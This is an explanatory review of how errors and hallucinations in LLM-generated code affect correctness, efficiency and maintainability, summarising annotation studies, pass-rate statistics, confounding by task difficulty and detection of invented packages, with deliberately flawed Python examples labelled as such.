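# How faulty LLM-generated code affects correctness, efficiency and maintainability, and how the effects are measured

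## Errors, hallucinations and the qualities of code they can damage

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text, including source code, to continue the text it is given. It can write a program from a description of a task. Faulty code is generated code with any defect. It may give wrong answers, waste time or memory, or make the software harder to change later. A wrong answer reaches the user at once, while a tangled function may cause no trouble until somebody has to change it.

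Some researchers distinguish code hallucinations from ordinary errors. A code hallucination is generated code that conflicts with the stated requirement, the surrounding code or established knowledge, such as a call to a function that does not exist. An ordinary error is any other defect, such as a loop that stops one step early in a program that otherwise follows the requirement and uses real functions.

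### From request to code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, generates code. The tool first assembles a prompt from the user's request, general instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the machine, such as the current folder. Software converts this text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, drawing each from the continuations it rates as likely, and software converts them back into text. The code does not run during this step, and *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) points out that without a compiler or interpreter at work, the model gets no warning if, for example, it writes a line that can never execute.

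In a coding agent such as Codex, a language model reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps. At each step, the model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The agent runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes to the user, and by then the main product is often the files the agent has edited. An agent can catch some of its own faults by running the code and checking the output. The output will show a crash, but it won't show that a variable name is confusing, or that the code is slow if the trial input is small.

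### Tests, reference solutions and pull requests

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) helped make tests the usual way to judge generated code when it introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, some comparable to easy interview questions. Each problem gives the model a signature (the function's name and its inputs) and a docstring (a short description of what the function should do, often with examples), and the model writes the rest. A problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an answer counts as correct if it passes all of them. Passing is evidence that the code is correct but far from proof, because seven or eight tests leave nearly all possible inputs untried.

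Every HumanEval problem also has a reference solution, written by a human. Earlier evaluations often compared the text of a generated program with the text of the reference, which works badly because many differently written programs do the same thing. When Chen and colleagues scored generated programs with BLEU, a measure of how much two texts overlap, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Reference solutions are still used to judge speed and memory use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, defines efficiency as running time and memory use relative to a reference solution.

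In a working software project, code usually has to pass human review as well as tests. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains the common procedure on GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code. A developer or an agent edits a separate copy of the project, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the edits into the main version. Reviewers discuss the changes line by line, and automated checks run the tests, build the program and scan the code for known problems. A maintainer decides whether to merge the change and may reject it for being hard to follow or repeating code the project already has, even if it passes every test.

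### Correctness, efficiency and maintainability

Software engineers have a standard vocabulary for software quality, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), added safety to an older list of eight characteristics. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reprints the text in full. The nine characteristics are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Research on faulty generated code draws on several of them, and most of the research outside security concerns three qualities taken from the list.

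Functional correctness is part of functional suitability. The standard defines it as a product's ability to give its intended users accurate results. In studies of generated code, it nearly always means passing a set of tests.

Under the standard, performance efficiency concerns whether a program does its work within specified limits on time and resources, including processor time, memory, storage and energy. A typical programming exercise has no such limits, which is one reason researchers instead compare the program with a reference solution.

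Maintainability is the ease with which the people responsible for a program can modify it, whether to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new requirements. The standard divides it into five parts:

- modularity, where a change to one component leaves the others alone;
- reusability in other systems;
- analysability, which covers finding the cause of a failure and judging what an intended change will affect;
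- modifiability, the capability to undergo changes without new defects;
- testability.

Readability is not listed as a separate quality. Kadam places it under analysability and modifiability, together with naming, structure, complexity and documentation. Treating it as part of maintainability is reasonable, because a person who cannot follow a function can hardly change it safely.

The standard also lists whom each characteristic affects. Correctness and efficiency matter to a program's users, while maintainability mainly affects its maintainers. A program can therefore satisfy its users for years while its code becomes harder to work on.

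The standard also distinguishes measures taken by inspecting the source code without running it, either by eye or with a tool (static analysis), from measures taken by running the program and observing what it does. Correctness and speed mostly require running the program, while maintainability is mostly measured from the source code. A draft companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), warns that values measured by running a program depend on the adequacy of the test cases and on how well they cover normal and exceptional conditions. Measures taken from source code are largely predictions. A high complexity count, for example, suggests that later changes will be difficult, but confirming this requires attempting such a change.

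The three qualities can come apart within a few lines. This Python function checks whether a list of numbers contains a repeat, and it passes all three of the tests below it:

```python
def has_duplicate(numbers):
    """Return True if any number occurs more than once."""
    f = 0
    for a in range(len(numbers)):
        for b in range(len(numbers)):
            if not (a == b or numbers[a] != numbers[b]):
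                f = f + 1
    return not f == 0

assert has_duplicate([3, 1, 3]) == True
assert has_duplicate([3, 1, 2]) == False
assert has_duplicate([]) == False
```

The function compares every position in the list with every other, and continues after finding a repeat. For a list of 10,000 numbers, that means 100 million pairs. A competent programmer would probably replace the body with one line, `return len(set(numbers)) < len(numbers)`. A set keeps only one copy of each value, so it is shorter than the list exactly when a value repeats, and building it takes a single pass. The tests use three-item lists, which are too short for the difference in speed to be noticeable.

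The function is also hard to read. The condition in the middle is a double negative, and the name `f` doesn't indicate what the variable holds. It looks like a count of duplicates, but for the list [3, 1, 3] it reaches 2, because the loops count each pair twice, once in each order. For three equal numbers it reaches 6. If a colleague later has to report how many repeats a list contains and returns `f`, the program will give wrong answers because of a maintainability problem that was already in the code.

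It is just as easy to write code that is short, fast and readable but wrong. The one-line version returns True for every list if the programmer types `<=` instead of `<`, because a set is never longer than the list it came from.

One quality of code is a poor predictor of the others, so a study that measures only one leaves much unknown about the rest. Of the 628 studies Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any quality beyond the one their technique was meant to improve.

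### Hallucinations and ordinary errors

To distinguish hallucinations from other errors, Liu and colleagues start with two ways a model can go wrong. It may lose information that it had, or it may keep the information but reason badly while turning it into code. Only the first corresponds to what researchers on ordinary text call hallucination. But an observer usually cannot tell from the finished code which of the two happened, so Liu and colleagues count code as a hallucination if it openly conflicts with an established fact, in a way that a reader can see without a chain of reasoning. The fact may come from the task description, the surrounding code or general knowledge, such as the rules of mathematics or the functions that a library actually contains.

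Their illustration is a HumanEval problem about a sequence it calls "Tribonacci". The problem gives two rules:

- if n is even, tri(n) = 1 + n / 2;
- if n is odd, tri(n) = tri(n − 1) + tri(n − 2) + tri(n + 1).

The value of tri(1) is fixed at 3. The rule for odd numbers is the awkward part, because it uses the next value in the sequence. For example, tri(3) is tri(2) + tri(1) + tri(4), or 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. The function must return the whole list from tri(0) to tri(n), so the right answer for n = 3 is [1, 3, 2, 8].

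Liu and colleagues show two programs for this task, and both fail. The first contains a hallucination. It sets tri(1) to 1, but the task gives 3, so a reader can see the conflict by comparing the two. With that starting value, the rule for odd numbers gives tri(3) = 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 instead of the 8 stated in the task.

The second program starts correctly with 1 and 3 and copies both rules correctly. It builds its list from the front, one value at a time. When it gets to tri(3), the list holds tri(0), tri(1) and tri(2), but the odd rule also needs tri(4), which is not in the list yet, so Python stops with an error. For n = 0, 1 or 2 the program works, because it never reaches the odd rule. A small fix would be to compute tri(4) directly from the first rule, since 4 is even. The program does its steps in the wrong order but does not contradict the task, so Liu and colleagues class the fault as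 an error of reasoning, which makes it an ordinary error in the sense used above.

Their definition of hallucination also excludes code with a plain syntax error, programs that carry out only some of the requirements without contradicting the rest, and output that breaks off halfway through a function. These defects are not necessarily milder than hallucinations, since a missing requirement can do more damage than a wrong constant.

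The line between hallucinations and other errors is not always clear. Liu and colleagues count one program as a hallucination because it gets the rule for "exclusive or", a basic operation on bits, wrong. They concede that the model may have recalled the rule correctly and made a mistake while writing it out, but they judge this less likely. Other researchers draw the line differently. For example, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, ask whether the code relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true.

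A hallucination does not always break the code. Liu and colleagues count useless statements as hallucinations because they conflict with the rest of the code. In one of their examples, generated by CodeLlama-7B, a loop steps through the positions of a list and contains an instruction that applies only once the position has passed the end of the list. That never happens, so the instruction does not affect the result, but a reader still has to work out that it does nothing. Other useless statements do run without affecting the output, and these can also increase running time.

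Most failures look alike from the outside. A test suite that records only passes and failures would give both Tribonacci programs the same result. Dasu and colleagues note that a wrong answer to a solvable task may be a bug or a fabrication, and that a test does not show which. How the program fails does not help much either. The second Tribonacci program crashes because of an ordinary error, but a program that uses an undefined variable will crash too, and Liu and colleagues count undefined variables as hallucinations. Somebody has to read the code against the task to tell ordinary errors from hallucinations, which is slow.

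Most measurements cover generated code as a whole and do not separate hallucinations from ordinary errors. Their figures often cannot be compared directly because researchers use different methods. In fewer studies, annotators have labelled faults by hand and recorded what each one damaged. Other researchers run generated code against tests, time it, scan it with static analysis tools, or ask maintainers whether they would merge it. Some also have people or agents extend the code later, or track it through real repositories to see which problems remain.

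## What annotators found when they labelled faulty code by hand

Liu and colleagues had annotators closely read 3,120 generated programs, mark every hallucination they found and record what it damaged. The work took about 300 hours. Annotators can link a particular fault to its consequence, which a test run can't do because it gives only one result for the whole program.

### How the labelling worked

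Five models wrote the programs: two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama-7B, a preview version of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model gave one answer to each of 624 tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 460 from CoderEval, a collection of functions from 43 Python and 10 Java open-source projects.

A CoderEval function may need a variable or helper function from elsewhere in its project, but the prompt contained only the task description. Without those definitions, the models were more likely to use undefined variables and call functions that didn't exist. A coding agent, by contrast, can look up the names in the project's files.

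All five models are old by late-2026 standards. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, passed the tests on 48.08% of the tasks, and CodeLlama-7B passed on 26.28%. Newer models probably produce a different mix of faults, since the mix already varied among these five. For four of them, the most common hallucination was code that did something other than what the task asked, but this type ranked third for DeepSeek-R1.

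*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers five more recent models, but only one type of hallucination, the invented package (a package is ready-made code that a program can install and use). The frequencies that Liu and colleagues report therefore describe their five models, not current ones. The links between faults and consequences should stay valid for longer, because an undefined variable stops a program whichever model wrote it.

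Two authors first labelled 500 programs and used them to write a codebook, a list of fault types with rules for applying them. Ten annotators, each with at least two years of experience in Python or Java, then labelled the rest. Two annotators read each program independently, along with the task description, the reference solution and the test results. They marked each hallucination's position, type, likely cause and impact, and could record more than one impact. When they disagreed, they discussed the case with a senior author, who made the final decision.

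To check how consistent the labels were, Liu and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two annotators each mark 80% of the programs as faulty and give the same label to 90% of all the programs. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

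Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across types, causes and impacts. That is high, but some of the labels were easy, since two people who can both see that a program failed its tests will rarely disagree about whether it works. The range doesn't show how well they agreed on efficiency or readability, where they had no test results to go by.

Agreement between annotators can depend heavily on what they label. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of models that repair bugs, reports an initial kappa of 0.82 for hallucinations in the repairs but only 0.49 for hallucinations in the model's understanding.

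### The four consequences

The annotators found hallucinations in 1,134 of the 3,120 programs, or 36.35%. Some programs had more than one, which brought the total to 1,212 hallucinated passages. Liu and colleagues sorted their impacts into four groups:

- incorrect functionality, 95.30%;
- poor readability, 14.27%, from tangled logic or irrelevant statements;
- low efficiency, 5.20%, from redundant steps, needless variables or a poor choice of algorithm;
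- poor maintainability and scalability, 3.88%, from bad structure, parts that depend too closely on one another or complicated function interfaces.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one passage can have several impacts. A wrong calculation in confusing code would count under both functionality and readability.

Liu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the total number of samples, but the base must be the hallucinated code, because barely a third of the 3,120 programs contained a hallucination. The percentages fit the 1,212 hallucinated passages, of which 1,155 made the program incorrect, 173 made it hard to read, 63 made it inefficient and 47 made it hard to maintain or scale. At most 2% of all 3,120 programs contained a hallucination that an annotator considered inefficient.

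The separate figure for maintainability is also lower than it would be under the international standard's definition. If readability is part of maintainability, as in the earlier discussion of that standard, the passages that harm maintainability make up at least 14.27% of the total, and 18.15% if no passage received both labels.

### From the type of fault to its consequence

Liu and colleagues also report how often programs with each type of hallucination passed their tests. The table lists the main types, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

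| Type of hallucination | Passages found | Of these, in programs that passed | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined variable | 205 | 1 | 0.49% |
| Conflict with a library or the project | 315 | 15 | 4.76% |
| Statement that runs without effect | 73 | 4 | 5.48% |
| Behaviour that conflicts with the task | 429 | 32 | 7.46% |
| Wrong or unsuitable algorithm | 60 | 20 | 33.33% |
| Statement that never runs | 7 | 4 | 57.14% |

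An undefined variable nearly always causes a crash. The function below should return the nth Fibonacci number, in a sequence that starts with 0 and 1 and in which every later number is the sum of the two before it. The loop is correct, but the last line returns a variable that does not exist:

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return result    # NameError: the answer is in a
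```

Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. If an undefined name is in a branch that no test enters, the program can pass its tests and crash later in use. A Java compiler rejects such a program before it runs.

Undefined variables also appear in larger collections of failures. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 generated C, C++, Java and Rust programs that did not compile or that crashed. All seven models in the study, including GPT-4.1-mini, made basic mistakes such as using undeclared variables and leaving out imports. The researchers compared the output of automatic classifiers with people's labels on a sample of 600 failures, then used a language model to classify the full set.

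Code that conflicts with a library or the project often crashes too. In one CoderEval task, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B had to write a method for a class that stored its data in `self.__order`, but it used `self.my_dict`, which the class did not have. The name is plausible, so only somebody who knows the class would notice the mistake by reading the method.

Code whose behaviour conflicts with the task can be harder to notice because it may run to the end and return a wrong answer. One task stated that the variable `register_value` was a key for looking up a value in a dictionary, but DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B treated it as one of the values. Conflicts with the task were the most common type overall, and 32 of the 429 cases were in programs that passed. The conflict may not have changed the results in some of these programs, and the tests may have missed it in others.

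An unsuitable algorithm can leave the answers right and make the program slow. This version of `fib` is correct for every n from 0 upwards:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The function calculates the same numbers repeatedly. For n = 10 it runs 177 times, which takes no noticeable time, and a test with that input would pass. For n = 40 it runs more than 331 million times, while the loop in the earlier version needs 40 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the low efficiency they found to gaps in the models' knowledge of algorithms. The pass rate for this type is 33.33%, which is higher than for most other types. The remaining cases occurred in programs that failed, partly because this type includes algorithms that give wrong answers as well as slow ones.

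A statement that never runs is usually only clutter:

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
        if i >= n:       # never true, because i stops at n - 1
            a = 0
    return a
```

The function returns the right number, and the extra check does little harm beyond taking up the next reader's time. Annotators found only seven statements of this type, four of them in programs that passed. The resulting rate of 57.14% is close to the 54.73% for programs without any hallucination, but it is weak evidence because the sample is so small.

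Programs containing statements that run without affecting the output have a much lower pass rate, 5.48%. Those statements can't have caused the failures, so something else must have been wrong in the 69 cases where the program failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that models write useless statements when they reason badly or have to guess at missing context. If so, the useless statements are a symptom of problems elsewhere in the program.

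The pass rates do not isolate the effect of each type of fault, because the tests ran the whole program, not just the single passage whose impact annotators judged.

The CodeLlama-7B program with the unreachable instruction, from the previous section, shows why a fault can be hard to classify. The program was supposed to find the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. It keeps a running total, but the unreachable instruction is the only one that would subtract anything from it, so every total starts with the first number in the list. For [2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 4], the smallest such total is 2, but the right answer is 1. An annotator could reasonably label the instruction as clutter, because deleting it would change nothing, or as the place where the program went wrong, because a working version might have been part of the solution.

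### Efficiency and maintainability judged by eye

The annotators had the best evidence for incorrect functionality, because they saw the test results. For efficiency, they had only the code. Liu and colleagues did not time the programs or account for compiler optimisations, which may remove wasted work before a program runs. They considered the effect of a single hallucination on running time hard to isolate by experiment. Nogueira and colleagues left out wrong output and slow programs because judging either requires reasoning about what the program should do, which they considered too subjective to repeat reliably over many samples.

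The evidence on maintainability has a similar gap. Nobody later tried to change the programs, so annotators could only predict whether a function would be hard to extend. The tasks also gave the models little room for design faults, because each answer was a single short function. Many of the costly problems in real software concern how files and components depend on one another, as when a system is divided into the wrong modules.

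The percentages could also be too low because they cover only hallucinations. Ordinary errors and clumsy but faithful solutions can be slow or hard to maintain too.

Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code*, counted such problems whether or not they came from a hallucination. They labelled 492 Python programs that CodeLlama-7B, CodeGemma-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had written for the HumanEval problems. These are small models and, like the ones above, old. Abbassi and colleagues use the word "inefficiency" for any shortcoming, including wrong logic, and they looked for problems of speed and maintainability in every program. Their percentages are very different:

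| Labelled problem | Liu and colleagues: share of 1,212 hallucinated passages | Abbassi and colleagues: share of 492 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect functionality or logic | 95.30% | 68.5% |
| Low efficiency | 5.20% | 34.15% |
| Poor readability | 14.27% | 4.67% |
| Poor maintainability | 3.88% | 21.14% |

The columns have different bases, so the difference between two figures in a row is not meaningful. The comparison does show how much the results depend on what annotators look for. Efficiency problems seem common when annotators count any avoidable waste, but rare when they count only problems caused by hallucinations. The 5.20% and 3.88% in Liu and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence that slow or hard-to-maintain code is rare.

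The higher percentages need as much caution, because Abbassi and colleagues marked a program as inefficient if a better solution existed and, like Liu and colleagues, did not time it. They found that 18.5% of the programs could have used a faster algorithm and 18.7% could have used less memory, for example by producing values one at a time instead of storing them all in a list. With the small inputs typical of HumanEval, a user might never notice either inefficiency.

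Most of the maintainability problems were also minor. In 17.48% of all programs the annotators found an unnecessary `else`, as in this function:

```python
def sign(x):
    if x < 0:
        return "negative"
    else:
        return "not negative"
```

The function ends as soon as it reaches a `return`, so the last line doesn't need the `else`, though many programmers would keep it. Duplicated code, which can force a maintainer to make the same correction in several places, occurred in only 2.44% of the programs.

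Abbassi and colleagues sent 784 emails asking programmers and researchers to rate how important it was to address each problem, on a scale from 1 to 5, and received 58 replies. Respondents gave duplicated code 3.02 and the unnecessary `else` 2.59. They gave wrong logic as a group 4.03, performance 3.52 and maintainability 3.31.

The labelling method may also have influenced the results. GPT-4o-mini assessed each program first, and the two annotators then checked its assessments and added to them. They labelled 40% of the programs together and the rest independently, with a kappa of 0.846 for the broad categories and 0.735 for the detailed ones. Two people who start from the same list of suspected problems are likely to agree more often than two who start without one.

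Abbassi and colleagues labelled every kind of problem in the same programs, so their results also show which ones occur together. Performance and maintainability problems may be linked, since 46% of the programs with a maintainability problem also had a performance problem, compared with 34.15% of all programs. Logic problems were less common in programs with a maintainability problem (58%) than in the whole sample (68.5%), so the 58% figure is not evidence of a link, although Abbassi and colleagues cite it when they suggest that flawed logic contributes to the other problems.

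Of the three models, CodeGemma-7B had the most logic problems (74.39% of its programs) and the fewest performance problems (23.17%), while CodeLlama-7B had the fewest logic problems (60.37%) and the most performance problems (48.78%). This is probably because many of CodeGemma-7B's programs did almost nothing. Annotators labelled 57.93% of its programs as having no meaningful logic, which includes functions with only comments, a fixed return value or an empty body. These functions are useless but not slow, so counts of slow or untidy code can rise as models improve and more of their programs do real work.

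### A larger collection of labels

*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) labels many more programs but records less about each one. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote five answers to each of 500 problems from HumanEval and APPS, another collection of programming tasks, giving 15,000 answers in total. Twenty annotators worked in pairs, and a third person decided when a pair disagreed. They marked 6,683 answers (44.6%) as hallucinated and recorded the lines in which the hallucinations occurred.

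This rate is higher than the 36.35% in Liu and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different tasks and definitions of hallucination, so the difference does not show that the newer group of models hallucinated more. Jia and colleagues define hallucinated code as code with valid syntax but the wrong meaning. This would also cover the Tribonacci program that does its steps in the wrong order, which Liu and colleagues class as a reasoning error. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of telling hallucinations from ordinary errors as an open problem.

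Jia and colleagues collected the labels to train a program that locates hallucinated lines, so they did not record whether a fault made the code wrong, slow or hard to maintain. They also report no kappa. Their program ranks the lines of an answer by how likely they are to be hallucinated, and with the best settings the top-ranked line was hallucinated in 42.53% of cases. Labelling by line works well for an undefined variable, which has an exact position, but much less well for a missing step, which has no line to label.

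## Separating the effect of hallucinations from that of other defects

A program that contains a hallucination and fails its tests might have failed anyway. Measuring the harm done by the hallucination would require removing it, leaving the rest of the program unchanged, and running the tests again. The harm cannot be measured by labelling alone, because each labelled program exists in only one version, but it can be roughly estimated from how often programs without hallucinations fail.

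### What the pass and fail counts imply

Liu and colleagues compared their annotators' labels with the test results for all 3,120 programs:

| | Failed | Passed | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hallucination | 1,063 | 71 | 1,134 | 93.7% |
| Without a hallucination | 899 | 1,087 | 1,986 | 45.3% |
| All programs | 1,962 | 1,158 | 3,120 | 62.9% |

Of the 1,962 programs that failed, 1,063 (54%) contained hallucinations. Many of these probably had other defects too, because programs without hallucinations failed 45.3% of the time. All 1,063 would have to be otherwise correct for hallucinations to have caused 54% of the failures, and for removing them to raise pass@1 from 37% to 71%.

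A lower estimate comes from supposing that, without their hallucinations, these programs would have failed as often as the others did:

- expected failures: 1,134 × (899 / 1,986) ≈ 513;
- failures avoided: 1,063 − 513 = 550;
- share of all failures avoided: 550 / 1,962 ≈ 28%.

Pass@1 would then rise to about 55%. The calculation assumes that programs with and without hallucinations come from equally difficult tasks and equally capable models, and have the same chance of ordinary errors. If hallucinations are more common on difficult tasks, the programs with hallucinations would have failed more than 45.3% of the time even without them, and the 28% figure is too high.

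The labels may be biased as well. Annotators saw the test results, including error messages, while they looked for hallucinations, so they may have searched harder for invented names in programs that crashed than in programs that passed. If, for example, they missed hallucinations in 100 of the passing programs, the same calculation would give 24% instead of 28%. Including any hallucinations they missed in failing programs would raise the estimate.

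### Confounding by task difficulty

Statisticians call a variable a confounder if it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Task difficulty is an obvious candidate, since a hard task makes a model more likely to hallucinate and also more likely to fail for other reasons. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Hallucinated programs that fail | Other programs that fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
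| Hard tasks | 95 of 100 (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 5 points |
| Easy tasks | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 40 points |
| All tasks | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 108 of 280 (38.6%) | 49 points |

The gap between hallucinated programs and the others is larger for all tasks together than for easy or hard tasks alone. Of the 120 hallucinated programs, 100 answer hard tasks, where nearly every program fails, while 180 of the 280 others answer easy tasks. The pooled comparison therefore mixes the effect of hallucinations with that of difficulty.

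One remedy is to compare programs with and without hallucinations separately for hard and easy tasks, then average the two gaps in failure rate, weighting each by its number of hallucinated programs. This method, called standardisation, gives (100 × 5 + 20 × 40) / 120, or about 11 percentage points, for the invented data. By this estimate, 5 hard-task failures and 8 easy-task failures would disappear without the hallucinations, which is 13 of the 213 failures, or 6%. The method used above for the real data would give 28%. The real data also gave 28%, but this is a coincidence, and the invented numbers don't show how large the bias in the real data is.

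There is good evidence that the real data have this problem. Annotators found 21 hallucinated passages per 100 programs on HumanEval, 39 on CoderEval's Python tasks and 51 on its Java tasks. CoderEval was also much harder, at least for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which passed 61.59% of the HumanEval tasks but only 14.78% of CoderEval's Python tasks.

For that model, Liu and colleagues also give the share of hallucinated programs in a random sample from each collection, 26.09% for HumanEval and 43.06% for CoderEval's Python tasks. These figures put limits on how often programs without hallucinations failed:

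- On CoderEval, 85.22% of the programs failed. Even if every hallucinated program was among them, 42.16% of all programs failed without a hallucination. That is 74% of the programs that had none.
- On HumanEval, 38.41% of the programs failed. Even if no failing program had a hallucination, that is only 52% of the programs that had none.

Allowing for some sampling error, the failure rate without hallucinations was therefore at least 74% on one collection and at most 52% on the other, so the single rate of 45.3% does not describe both collections well.

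The choice of model and the complexity of the prompt are other likely confounders. Of the five models, CodeLlama-7B had the most hallucinations and the lowest pass rate, while DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest hallucinations and the highest pass rate. Annotators also rated the complexity of each prompt from 1 to 3, and the more complex prompts had more hallucinations. Since all five models answered every task, a better analysis could compare answers to the same task with and without hallucinations, adjusting for the model. It would still not account for unrecorded differences between the answers.

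### How the definition changes the result

The counts in the four cells also depend on the definition of a hallucination. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) chose a very wide one for CodeMirage, a collection of hallucinated programs. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, code is hallucinated if it has one or more defects, including syntax errors, logical errors, dead code and security vulnerabilities. A program that fails a valid test has some defect, so all 899 failures in the second row would move to the first, and the share of failures with a hallucination would rise from 54% to 100%. This definition covers nearly all faulty code, so it leaves no separate effect of hallucinations to estimate.

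In CodeHalu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tied the definition of hallucination to execution. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) describes this definition as covering plausible code that cannot run or does not meet its requirements. Running the code makes the labels easy to reproduce. But if a program has to fail before it counts as hallucinated, the 71 hallucinated programs that passed would be excluded, and the link between hallucination and incorrect code becomes partly circular, because a high hallucination rate would mostly restate a low pass rate.

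The same difficulty affects some recent work on bug repair. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* treats the limited number of "plausible" patches, usually meaning those that pass the tests, as evidence that hallucination in repairs is common. GPT-5 did best, with 55.9% of its patches plausible when it also had to predict which lines a test would run. The remaining patches may include invented functions, but a patch that misses one of a bug's two causes would also fail.

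Liu and colleagues avoid this circularity because their definition does not depend on whether the program passes. However, it requires an annotator to judge whether a conflict with an established fact is obvious enough to count.

Dasu and colleagues instead propose asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is based on. They call a wrong boundary in a quicksort function an error, because the algorithm is real and only one detail needs correcting. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains a hallucination, because that module does not exist and debugging cannot make the import work.

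This test is clear for invented modules but less so for some of the faults in the previous section. If a function returns `result` when the answer is in `a`, a debugger can correct the name, which suggests an ordinary error, but Liu and colleagues count it as a hallucination. Reclassifying the 204 undefined variables in failing programs as ordinary errors could reduce the share of failures that involve a hallucination from 54% to as little as 44%. The first Tribonacci program, which starts from the wrong value, is even harder to classify. A debugger could fix it by changing one number, yet Dasu and colleagues mention plausible but wrong constants among the hallucinations that are hard to catch.

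They avoid the ambiguity in their own experiment by using requests that nobody can fulfil, such as a request to use a package that was never published. Any code presented as fulfilling such a request must be a hallucination. They gave 17 models 270 of these requests, along with 91 controls, which were impossible requests minimally edited to make them possible. The models hallucinated in 54% of their answers to the impossible requests and 5% of their answers to the controls. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

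The matched requests help to isolate what makes a model hallucinate, but they do not measure how much a hallucination damages a program, because an impossible request has no correct program to compare against. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code uses only real packages and should run, and the falsehood is in a comment, a function name or the explanation. Removing such a hallucination might mean rewriting one sentence of a comment, which would not change any test result.

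Miranda-Pena and colleagues' definition comes closest to requiring that the hallucination caused the failure. They define hallucinated code as code that would work if the made-up functions or arguments it uses existed. But in practice they count four kinds of Python error: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute and a value of the wrong type. These errors do not show that the rest of the program would have worked.

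Some apparent hallucinations are caused by unclear task descriptions rather than by the model. When the researchers inspected 600 apparent hallucinations, 200 from each of three sets of tasks, they traced 36.9% of those from Odex and 34.1% of those from BigCodeBench to tasks that did not make the expected input or output clear. In DS-1000, whose prompts are longer, the figure was 1.1%. A BigCodeBench task might mention a "Dataset", for example, and the model would write code for a table with named columns when the test supplied a plain array. Such code can crash with a type error even though it is a reasonable answer to the task as written.

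### Hallucinations that software can check

Software can detect invented packages by looking up each name in a public registry, which seems to remove the need for judgement. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, did this for Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. They gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and extracted 48,494 references to crates from the answers. Of these, 10,779 (22.23%) matched no name on their list, which combined the official registry with Rust's built-in crates and known alternative names.

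However, Zheng and colleagues report that 45.47% of the hallucinations were real modules (named parts of a crate) that the code treated as crates. The most frequent was `thread`, which belongs to Rust's standard library and needs either an import or its full path, `std::thread`. A debugger can add the missing path, so this would be an ordinary error by Dasu and colleagues' test.

A few of the names may not have come from the models. The ten most frequent include `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset`, which look like the real Rust names `RefCell`, `u32` and `HashSet` with a stray "t" in front. The extraction software probably misread a tab character, often written as `\t`. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their software can mistake other identifiers for crates. Although the lookup is exact, its result depends on whether the software extracted the right names.

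They also did not compile the programs, so the study gives a rate of suspicious references but does not estimate how many programs those references broke. An unresolved crate would normally stop a Rust program from compiling, but other errors in the same program might also stop it.

In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) connect each hallucination to a consequence. They took files from GitHub, cut a short piece out of each and had Claude Sonnet write a false replacement that differed from the original in exactly one element: a method, a named argument, a variable or an import. For instance, in a program that uses the data library pandas, the replacement might call `df.remove_nulls()`, a plausible method that does not exist.

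The researchers then ran both versions. They kept a pair only if the original ran without errors and the altered version stopped with the error they expected. After three experts reviewed these pairs, 1,951 remained, in seven languages.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a hallucination by planting it in working code, a method called fault seeding. The original and the altered version are otherwise identical, so if only the altered version crashes, the hallucination must have caused the crash. Comparing separately generated programs cannot isolate a fault as cleanly, because the programs may differ in other ways.

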